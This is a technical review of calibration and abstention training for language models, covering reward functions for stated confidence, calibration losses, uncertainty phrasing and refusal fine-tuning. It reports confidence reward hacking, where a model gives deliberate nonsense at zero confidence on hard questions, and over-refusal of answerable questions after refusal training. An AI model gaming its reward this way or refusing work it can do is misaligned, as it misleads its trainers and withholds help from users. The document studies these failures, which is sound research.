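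The table compares six rewards. Nonsense with zero confidence earns 0 under all of them.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Honest attempt, p = 0.3 | Honest attempt, p = 0.6 | Nonsense pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | never |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.09 | 0.36 | never |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −0.12 | 0.12 | p is below 0.5 |
| 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −0.31 | −0.07 | p is below about 0.65 |
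| −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.21 | −0.24 | p is anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.05 | 0.23 | never |

The fifth row is the Brier score with no reward for correctness. It makes nonsense the best response to every question the model is unsure of, and accuracy fell almost to zero when Damani and colleagues trained a model this way.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They warn that a model may do it only on hard questions, so overall accuracy can still rise during training and hide the fault.

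A model doesn't always learn to hack a reward that can be hacked. With the doubled Brier penalty, small gains in accuracy raise the expected reward whenever p is above 0.25. A model at p = 0.4 expects −0.08, so it would do better by giving up, but it would also gain from being slightly more accurate. Whether it learns to give up may depend on whether it happens to try nonsense answers early in training. That could be why the log score led to collapse in a toy task that Damani and colleagues designed but not on their question-answering data.

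### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues characterise the safe rewards in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, both with continuous first derivatives. They prove that no strategy beats a full effort with honest confidence exactly when three conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c at every confidence level. A slightly higher stated confidence brings a gain if the answer is right and a loss if it is wrong, and this ratio makes the two cancel on average when c equals p.
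- f never falls as confidence rises, and g never rises.
- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If f rises and g falls over the whole range, honest confidence is also the only optimum. The plain reward of 1 or 0 meets the three conditions, but its f and g are constant, so the reward does not depend on the stated confidence.

The condition at zero confidence prevents hacking. Under honest reporting, a small rise in p changes the expected reward at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference never falls as p rises, so if it isn't negative at zero, it isn't negative anywhere. A proposed reward therefore passes if, at zero confidence, it gives a right answer at least as much as a wrong one. The RLCR reward gives 0 for both, so it passes. The doubled Brier penalty gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails. The log score fails too,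 but Tan and colleagues show how to make it safe in practice. They multiply the log terms by about 0.19 and don't let the model state a confidence below 1/202, which excludes the range where hacking would increase the expected reward.

They also prove that every safe reward can be built from the abstention rule of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose the model states a confidence c, and the trainer scores it at every threshold t between 0 and 1. The model counts as answering at thresholds below c and as abstaining, for 0 points, at thresholds above c. Averaging the scores with a weight w(t) gives

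f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Any continuous, nonnegative weight produces a safe reward, provided that the integral for f is finite. Conversely, every safe reward has this form, apart from a constant added to f and an equal or smaller constant added to g. Equal weights give the last row of the table, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. A weight of 2(1 − t), which counts low thresholds more heavily, gives exactly the RLCR reward. Scoring stated confidence therefore amounts to penalising wrong answers and averaging the resulting rewards over many penalties.

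If a trainer wants the model to give up below a confidence threshold a, Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting f(a) from f and g(a) from g. With the RLCR reward, an honest attempt is then worth (p − a)², which rises with accuracy only above a. However, nonsense with zero confidence is now worth a², so an attempt earns a higher reward only when p is greater than 2a. With a threshold of 0.3, giving up would be the better strategy up to 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.5 no attempt could earn more than giving up. It is safer to train the model to answer every question with a confidence and apply the threshold afterwards, as Che and colleagues recommend.

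### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Rewards with the same optimum can penalize deviations from it differently. This matters because a model with limited size or training time will not report its success probability exactly.

If a model's success probability is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers its expected RLCR reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.7. Under the Brier-log hybrid, the penalty is 0.13 for stating 0.9 and 0.05 for stating 0.5, so a model that is unsure of its own success rate does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues also construct rewards that penalize understating confidence more, including one with a penalty of 0.018 for stating 0.9 and 0.024 for stating 0.5.

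They arrange these rewards on a spectrum. The reward for correctness alone, which doesn't penalize any level of confidence, is at the overconfident end, the RLCR reward is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the underconfident end. The biases of the models they trained mostly followed this order. A trainer who considers false confidence worse than needless doubt, as in medical dosing, could choose a reward towards the underconfident end, and honest confidence would still be the best strategy.

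### When a direct loss does the same job

If a model chooses from a fixed list of options, the trainer can read its probability for every option and may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, which routes court communications to the right office. The paper also gives an identity that connects the two approaches and credits it to the developer of an open reimplementation of a commercial decision model.

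Suppose the model picks option a with probability pₐ, and let yₐ be 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. The reward is yₐ − pₐ, or "correct minus stated probability". Basic policy-gradient training multiplies the gradient of log pₐ by the reward, so the average update is

Σ pₐ (yₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = Σ (yₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − yₐ)²

The first step uses the fact that pₐ ∇log pₐ equals ∇pₐ. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so on average this reward moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. With the plain reward of 1 or 0, the average update raises the probability of the correct option, so the best strategy over many similar questions is to put all the probability on the option that is most often right, even if it is right only 60% of the time.

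When the trainer knows the correct option, minimising the Brier score directly is better than reinforcement learning, because it has the same optimum and avoids the noise of sampling one option at a time. Reinforcement learning is useful when the trainer sees only the result of the chosen action. For example, sending a document to one office shows whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been. Reinforcement learning also suits models that reason in free text before answering, because the trainer has to sample the reasoning.

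A direct loss also removes the incentive to give up by deliberately choosing a wrong answer, because it scores the probability of the correct option, whichever option the model would have picked. This makes the log score safe here. Antunes and colleagues combine it with a Brier-type score because the log score strongly corrects confident mistakes and the bounded Brier term keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating.

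Ordinary supervised fine-tuning already applies the log score to every token, but this rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, not admitting that a fact is unknown. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model with well-calibrated text probabilities will still make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, with an error rate roughly at least as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors and include examples of abstention. A KL penalty that holds a model close to a calibrated base model would therefore tend to preserve the base model's guesses along with its calibration.

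### What the proofs assume

The theorems about rewards describe the best possible strategy, but training may not reach it. Che and colleagues show that the abstention rule can fail badly when combined with a KL penalty. If answering every question would lose points on average, early updates make the model more likely to refuse, even on questions it could answer, because the same weights control the decision on all of them. As answering becomes rare, the reward has less effect on that decision, and the KL penalty's pull towards the original model weakens by the same factor. The model can then get stuck refusing almost everything.

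They reproduced this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 test questions that the model could answer well. The model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. They chose training questions that met the conditions for collapse and reduced the decision to a single first token, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen but not how common it is.

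The training algorithm can also change the threshold. The widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. If one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty. A wrong answer then discourages answering as strongly as a right answer encourages it, which moves the threshold to 0.5. In the earlier example with t = 0.75, training would teach the model to answer the question it has a 0.6 chance of getting right, although the rule was meant to discourage this.

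The proofs also assume the grader is always right. Suppose a grader rejects one in ten correct answers and accepts no false ones. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct then has an 81% chance of passing, so the best confidence to state is 81%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their theorems don't cover partial credit, and they also leave open what a model should do when a question lacks necessary information. The model could say with full confidence that information is missing, or guess with a confidence near zero.

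The success probability p also depends on the training questions. Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so p reflects what the model can't work out from the information and computation it has. In practice, p is the success rate across training questions the model can't tell apart. Suppose the training questions cover only adult medicine, and the model gets 80% of a certain kind right. If it can't distinguish these from questions about children, of which it gets only 40% right, every strictly safe reward would train it to state 80% for both, which would be far too high for children. Antunes and colleagues note a similar limit on methods that guarantee a maximum error rate for the questions a model chooses to answer. The guarantee holds only if the data used to set the threshold are statistically interchangeable with the data the model meets in use. None of these proofs guarantees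 calibrated confidence in a domain the training questions didn't cover.

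## Supervised experiments on confidence: adding a calibration loss or uncertainty statements

Fine-tuning on labelled multiple-choice questions often makes a model overconfident, because the model can keep raising the probability of training answers it has already learned. This happens even though ordinary supervised training already applies the log score, which should in theory teach accurate confidence without an added term. Researchers have tried to prevent this overconfidence with added losses, and have also trained models to state their uncertainty in words.

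### Keeping the pretraining task going

An early attempt added a loss term unrelated to confidence. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) started with RoBERTa, a small model pretrained to fill in hidden words. It was fairly well calibrated at that task, with an ECE between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven collections of text. They then fine-tuned it to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. After three passes over the data, its average confidence was close to 100% even on Wikipedia passages, which aren't pairs of questions.

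Their remedy was to continue the pretraining task during fine-tuning. While the model learned to classify Quora question pairs, it also filled in hidden words in Wikipedia text, and the added term penalised the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the original RoBERTa. A second, smaller penalty discouraged large internal activations. ECE on the Quora pairs fell from 2.4% to 0.9%, while accuracy dropped from 91.3% to 90.5%. ECE fell further on paraphrases from Twitter, which the model had not trained on, from 10.1% to 1.3% with no loss of accuracy.

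Simpler ways of keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original were less consistent. LoRA lowered ECE on the Quora pairs to 1.1% but left it at 8.6% on Twitter, and on a commonsense task it raised ECE from 1.4% to 5.1%. A penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values gave the lowest ECE of any method on one unfamiliar test (0.9%) but reduced accuracy by 1.5 points. He and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to any of these models, so the comparison omits the alternative that needs the least computation.

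They also tried label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct option from 100% to, say, 90% and divides the other 10% among the wrong options. This discourages extreme confidence on every question, whether or not the model can answer it correctly. Combined with the hidden-word term, label smoothing cut ECE on unfamiliar commonsense questions from 5.2% to 1.6% but raised it on the Twitter pairs from 1.3% to 2.2%.

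Like a KL penalty, this approach works only if the starting model is well calibrated, and chat models have usually lost some calibration in post-training.

### Repairing a model after preference training

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the overconfidence of aligned models, which they attribute to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would give that answer 70% of the probability the two answers share, but RLHF and DPO tend to push its share well above that. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency appears on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong.

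The diagnosis is plausible, but no experiment in the paper varies the degree of collapse to test whether calibration changes with it. One of the four test models, Vicuna-7B, also fits the diagnosis poorly. The paper lists it as an RLHF model, but the appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised training.

The other three models were Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-7B, all trained with DPO. The researchers chose the four partly because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was already decent. They pooled questions from MMLU, a medical entrance-exam set and an elementary science set, using 3,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters.

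They tested two training recipes. The plain version trains the model only to predict the correct letter. The regularised version also trains it to predict every token of the question, and adds a calibration loss that works as follows:

1. Sort the training questions into equal-width bins by the model's confidence in its top option.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each bin.
3. Make that accuracy the target confidence for the top option of every question in the bin, and divide the remainder among the other options in their existing order.
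4. Penalise the squared difference between these targets and the model's probabilities, and recalculate the targets after each pass over the data.

For example, if the model correctly answers 350 of the 500 questions in its top bin, the target for all 500 is 0.7. The table gives the ECE on test questions from the same sources, with accuracy in brackets where training changed it.

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Plain fine-tuning | With calibration loss |
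|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 | 0.190 (64%) | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 | 0.122 (45%) | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 | 0.101 (68%) | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 | 0.187 (65%) | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

Neither recipe made the models worse at general conversation. GPT-4 chose replies from the plainly fine-tuned models over replies from the original models in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

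### How much the calibration loss contributed

Plain fine-tuning, which has no calibration term, gave every model its lowest ECE. Xiao and colleagues report that adding the term made little difference, so they left it out. The term probably had little effect because training on the correct letter already applies the log score to the same probabilities that ECE measures here.

The regularised version's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% for Llama, but the calibration loss did not cause this rise. The researchers repeated the training with different weights on that loss, including zero.

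| Weight of calibration loss | Llama ECE | Llama accuracy | Vicuna ECE | Vicuna accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 90% | 0.122 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0.154 | 84% | 0.162 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.090 | 83% | 0.047 | 60% |
| 1.8 | 0.018 | 44% | 0.105 | 39% |
| Calibration loss alone | 0.000 | 25% | 0.013 | 23% |

With the calibration loss weighted at 1, Llama was no better calibrated than without it and was 6 points less accurate. Olmo2 and Mistral also had unchanged expected calibration error (ECE), and their accuracy fell by 3 and 8 points, respectively. Only Vicuna became clearly better calibrated, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. At a weight of 0.4, ECE rose for all four models.

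One possible reason is that the algorithm measures accuracy on the training questions. As the model learns those answers, its accuracy on them rises above its accuracy on new questions, and the confidence targets rise too. The loss then trains the model to be more confident than it should be. Measuring each bin's accuracy on held-out questions would avoid this.

The last row of the table gives the results of training without a task loss. The calibration loss does not reward correct answers, so the models became random guessers like the one described earlier, with near-zero ECE and about 25% accuracy.

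Llama scored 90% on the test questions after learning to predict the text of 3,000 questions, compared with 64% after training on the answer letters alone. On ARC-Challenge, a separate set of school science questions, the plain and regularised versions of Llama both scored 80%. Overlap between training and test questions would produce this pattern, and the paper describes no check for it.

Temperature scaling had lower classwise ECE, which averages the calibration error over every option, than plain fine-tuning for all four models (0.034 against 0.058 for Llama), although plain fine-tuning had lower ECE on the chosen letter for all four. Temperature scaling also had lower ECE than the regularised version for Olmo2 and Mistral.

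Some of these rankings depend on the number of bins. With ten bins, Olmo2's ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.116 after temperature scaling and 0.023 after plain fine-tuning. With 14 bins, the figures were 0.027 and 0.057, which reverses the ranking. Plain fine-tuning did better in six of the eight comparisons of ECE on the chosen letter with ten bins, and in five with 14.

The label smoothing results are also puzzling. Training with a small amount of smoothing should be nearly the same as plain fine-tuning, yet it left Llama's ECE at 0.190 instead of 0.024. Either the smoothing was heavy or the two runs differed in some other way.

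The researchers fitted a temperature only to the original models, so the most useful comparison for someone adapting a model to a domain is missing. Fine-tuning without the calibration loss gave Llama 90% accuracy and an ECE of 0.088. Fitting a temperature to that fine-tuned model might have given better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues later ran their own tests on the same four models. Both groups chose these models because they were badly calibrated, so neither set of experiments shows what an added loss does to a model that starts out well calibrated.

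### Does high accuracy rule out good calibration?

Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE of their more accurate models with a theory of two regimes. The threshold between them is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of exactly zero. Models below the threshold are "calibratable", meaning that they could reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. Models above it are "non-calibratable" and must have some calibration error.

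The second claim is true by definition. If a model above the threshold had zero ECE, its own accuracy would have set the threshold. Neither the definition nor the theorems show how large the error has to be. The theorems do include a lower bound, but it is on the average gap between a model's probabilities and those of the best zero-ECE model. A more accurate model must differ from that model, but a model can differ from it and still be calibrated. The paper proves that classwise ECE is never larger than this gap, so a large gap is compatible with a small ECE.

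The bounds also assume that a model can represent any probability distribution. Such a model could assign 100% probability to the correct answer every time, which would give it perfect accuracy and zero ECE. The threshold would then be 100%, which no model could exceed.

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent a model from being calibrated. Suppose a model is right 83% of the time, and we keep all its answers but report 83% confidence for each one. On similar questions, its ECE for the chosen option would be zero. This confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, but it shows that 83% accuracy doesn't require an ECE of 0.090. Limits on what a given network can learn in training could still create a trade-off. The paper acknowledges that the threshold for any particular architecture is unknown.

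### Training the number a model states

All of these experiments concern the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters or classes, which users rarely see. For free-text answers, developers can train the model's stated confidence directly.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did this with a Brier score. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a number from 0 to 100. Before it commits to a number, the trainer reads the probability qᵢ of each possible number i, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

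Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong and the model assigns equal probability to "90" and "10", the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. Moving all the probability to "10" would reduce the loss to 0.01.

As with the RLCR reward, which uses the same scoring rule, the best strategy is to state the number closest to the true chance of being right. But here the trainer can calculate the expected loss over all 101 numbers instead of sampling one. The loss also updates the model only through the confidence number, so it creates no incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose.

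Training used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and took about four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows results on held-out HotpotQA questions before and after training.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 36% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 29% → 29% |
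| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 32% → 30% |

The method worked very well for two models and much less well for Qwen, which remained badly overconfident. AUROC also rose, which no fixed rescaling of the stated confidence scores could have achieved. Some of the gains carried over to other tasks, but so did the drop in accuracy, which was 3 to 6 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

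To limit such side effects, the researchers added an ordinary supervised loss to the Brier term. This lowered Llama's ECE from 0.072 to 0.041, but raised Ministral's from 0.103 to 0.180 and Qwen's slightly. Combining the two losses therefore requires tuning for each model, even when the supervised loss is only meant to keep the model's behaviour stable.

Li and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they froze the Llama model and trained only a separate output layer to estimate confidence from the model's final internal state. When initialized with the model's own word embeddings, this layer did nearly as well as the full method on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.736 against 0.738 and an ECE of 0.058 against 0.041. It was further behind on the other tasks, but it can't make the answers worse because it doesn't change the model.

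### Training a model to flag its own doubts

A single confidence score is of little use for a long answer that mixes true and false claims. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT, a method that trains models to follow each answer with a list of the claims they are unsure about.

The researchers split human-written answers into separate claims. For each token in a claim, they took the alternatives to which the model assigned a high probability. They then divided the total probability of the alternatives that preserved the claim's meaning by the total probability of those that either preserved or contradicted it. For the claim that Paris has three million people, the model might give 0.3 to "three" and 0.6 to other numbers, for a ratio of 0.33. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its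 tokens' ratios. The researchers labelled the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar to the model.

One version of UNIT removes the unfamiliar claims from the training answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the edited answers raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 50% to 71% but made the biographies less informative. The other version keeps the answers intact and lists the unfamiliar claims at the end. This had no significant effect on the truthfulness or informativeness of the answers themselves, so any benefit must come from the list.

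The researchers scored the lists by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of doubtful claims that the model flagged and the share of sound claims that it left alone. Random flagging scores 50%. When "doubtful" meant uncertain by the model's own probabilities, the models scored 57% to 72%. When it meant factually wrong, they scored 50% to 55%. Better training couldn't have closed much of this gap, because even flags taken directly from the uncertainty measure, with the most favourable threshold, reached only 57% to 66% at detecting false claims.

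Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, aimed only to make the uncertainty a model expresses match its own uncertainty. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, requires no reference answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how many of the other samples were consistent with each answer. They then added a phrase to reflect that level of agreement, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% or "certain" for above 90%, and trained the model on its own hedged answers.

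Fine-tuning raised three models' scores from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 on the faithfulness scale described earlier, where a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Asking the original models to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, lost 0.4 to 3.3 points of accuracy on three question sets when the uncertainty phrases were placed within the answers.

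These scores don't capture a problem with the wording. On the main test, the OLMo2 13B model called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20% of the time. A reader would take "It is impossible that she directed the film" as a denial, but it only means that the model's samples disagreed about who did. The accuracy measure checks only whether the text contains the correct name, so it counts such a denial as correct if the name is right. "I don't know" would be clearer when confidence is very low, but the model would have to be trained to abstain.

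### Consistency and truth

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trains a model to express confidence that matches how consistent its answers are, while ConfTuner trains it to express confidence that matches how often they are correct. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions several times each, never changes its answers, and gets 70 of them right. A perfectly faithful model would say "certain" for all 100. A calibrated one would express about 70% confidence on average, and ideally less on the 30 it gets wrong. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

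They defend the narrower aim by arguing that calibration training needs an answer key and can change what the model believes, while their method only reveals uncertainty that is already there. The method is therefore useful in fields where correct answers are scarce. But it protects less against the effects of domain fine-tuning, which can make a model repeat the same mistake consistently. Faithful tuning after the domain training would teach the model to label such mistakes "certain". If it came before, the hedges would describe a distribution of answers that the domain training then changed.

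The UNIT results suggest that this difference matters in practice, because a user who takes an empty list of doubts to mean that the facts are right would often be misled.

### When the training data contain few errors

Training a model to match its confidence to its accuracy requires examples of its wrong answers, which become scarce as the model improves. If every training answer is right, the ConfTuner loss is lowest when the model always states 100% confidence, and every bin in Xiao and colleagues' method has a target of 100%. Reusing the same questions in domain fine-tuning worsens the shortage, because the model soon learns to answer them correctly. UNIT would still flag a quarter of the claims because its threshold is a percentile, but those might all be claims the model reliably gets right.

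Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to create the missing errors. They made a weaker copy of a model by randomly disabling parts of its attention layers (dropout) or by training it to get familiar questions wrong (unlearning). They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the weaker copy's internal states whether its answers to 1,000 easy questions were right. They applied this probe to the original model on much harder questions. The original model's weights, and so its answers, stayed the same.

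For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a probe trained on the unmodified model had an ECE of 0.551. Training the probe on the dropout copy instead cut the ECE to 0.179. Across three models, two hard tests and two probe positions, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 cases. However, AUROC fell in six of the 12, including the Llama example above, where it dropped from 0.685 to 0.624.

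Artificial errors therefore taught the probes to be less confident in general, but not to recognise which answers were wrong. Llama got 25% of the GPQA questions right, and stating 25% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.186, better than the dropout probe's 0.227. The method helps when a trainer has no hard questions and so can't know that 25% figure. But it also makes the probes less confident on questions the model can answer. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was right 98% of the time on an easy science test. For the probe that read the model's state after its answer, dropout raised the ECE on this test from 0.008 to 0.181, while unlearning raised it only to 0.014. However, unlearning generally helped less on the hard questions.

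## Supervised experiments on abstention: teaching or protecting "I don't know"

A reader may act on an answer even when the model states only 10% confidence in it. Abstaining avoids this, but the model then has to decide which questions to decline. Some researchers teach this decision by rewriting the target answers in the training data. Others start with a chat model that already declines questions it can't answer, and try to keep fine-tuning from removing this behavior.

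### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it supplies answers even to questions the model could not have answered beforehand. Their method keeps the usual loss and changes the data:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. Questions it answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.
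3. Every example keeps its reference answer. After the answer comes a prompt asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using factual questions and MMLU. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when correct answers rank near the top. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but often by less than a point. The largest gain, from 51.9 to 68.9 for LLaMA-13B on MMLU, partly reflects a weak baseline, since the smaller LLaMA-7B scored 58.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

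R-Tuning also made the models decline 87% to 99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, this test contained no answerable questions, so it can't rule out blanket refusal.

Yang and colleagues sorted questions more finely. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions, and tried several ways of turning the results into training targets:

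- **Threshold.** A question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. Its target is one of the model's own correct answers. The target for an unknown question is a fixed apology for being unable to answer.
- **Threshold with confidence.** The targets are the same, except that answers to known questions begin with a statement of confidence based on how many of the ten samples were right.
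- **All samples.** All ten answers go into the training data, with an apology in place of each wrong one. A question with three right answers therefore appears three times with an answer and seven times with an apology.

They measured the results by comparing each model before and after training. The over-conservativeness score is the over-refusal measure described earlier. To calculate the prudence score, they took the questions that the original model got wrong or declined, removed those that the trained model answered correctly, and found the share of the rest that the trained model declined.

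Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly. After training, it declines 7 of the 70, so over-conservativeness is 10%. Of the 30, it now answers 2 correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 18. Prudence is the share it declines of the 28 it still doesn't answer correctly, or 64%. Yang and colleagues average prudence with 100% minus over-conservativeness to get an overall honesty score, here 77%. A model that always declines or never declines scores 50%.

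| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Prompt allowing refusal, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Threshold | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Threshold with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The threshold methods did better than the prompt on all three measures. Using all the samples gave the highest prudence but also the most over-refusal. None of these methods made the model noticeably worse at tasks such as summarising or creative writing, where GPT-4's average rating of its answers fell from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10 at worst.

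The two methods treat new facts in opposite ways, which matters for domain fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues replace the answers the model doesn't know with apologies, so the model learns to decline those questions but doesn't learn the facts. R-Tuning keeps the new facts in the training data and labels them "unsure", but the label becomes wrong once the model learns the fact.

### Why models learn to refuse too much

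Some apparent over-refusal comes from the rule used to label questions as unknown, which the model is then trained to refuse. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten answers per question, but their main rule counted a question as known only if all ten were right. If a model gets a question right six times in ten, Yang and colleagues would train it to answer, while Cheng and colleagues would train it to refuse. Under the abstention rule described earlier, refusing at a 60% chance of success makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

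Supervised training on these labels made Llama-2-7B-Chat decline most unknown questions, but also some that it could answer. Cheng and colleagues reduced these unnecessary refusals with DPO. They trained a model on half the data, sampled its replies to the other half, and formed preference pairs that ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. A likely reason this helped is that training on the pairs directly lowers the probability of refusing a known question, whereas supervised training lowers it only indirectly, by raising the probability of the answer. DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to write the refusal sentence accurately, so they added a supervised loss on the preferred replies.

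Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, describe two conflicts in the training data that cause models to refuse questions they can answer. In a static conflict, two questions have nearly the same internal representation, but the training target is an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. The model can't easily separate them, so it also refuses the one it knows. In a dynamic conflict, the model becomes able to answer a question during fine-tuning while the target is still "I don't know". After the researchers briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the questions it knew best, its probability of the correct answer rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 0.5.

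Their remedy, CRaFT, uses this brief training as a rehearsal. It discards unknown questions on which the model improved during the rehearsal. It uses the remaining unknown questions that the model answers with the least certainty as examples of refusal, and adds the known questions that the model answers with the most certainty. It then trains a fresh copy of the original model on this selection. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages of all questions.

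| Training | MMLU: right | Wrong | Refused | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
| Refusals chosen by correctness alone | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but it made the model refuse more and give fewer right answers on both tests. Zhu and colleagues count this as an improvement because of their scoring method. When the original model answers everything, their score is the percentage of right answers minus a weighted percentage of wrong ones, where the weight is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. On MMLU that weight is about 2, so CRaFT scores 34.0 and the simpler method 20.4. With equal weights, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3. CRaFT's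 extra refusals were better than random because they removed more wrong answers than right ones, but whether the result is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

Not every answer lost on TriviaQA was an over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no examples of refusal, lowered the share of right answers from 66.8% to 55.0%, which is more than half of the fall to 45.4% after refusal training. A reader who compared the refusal-trained model only with the original would attribute the whole loss to refusal training.

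*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a second method from the same group, changes how much each refusal example counts in training. It uses the gradient, the direction in which one training example moves the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other. A good refusal example therefore has a gradient close to the average for unknown questions but far from the one that would make the model refuse known questions. GRAIT selects examples by the first property and uses the difference between the two to set each example's weight in the loss. The paper reports better overall performance than earlier refusal training.

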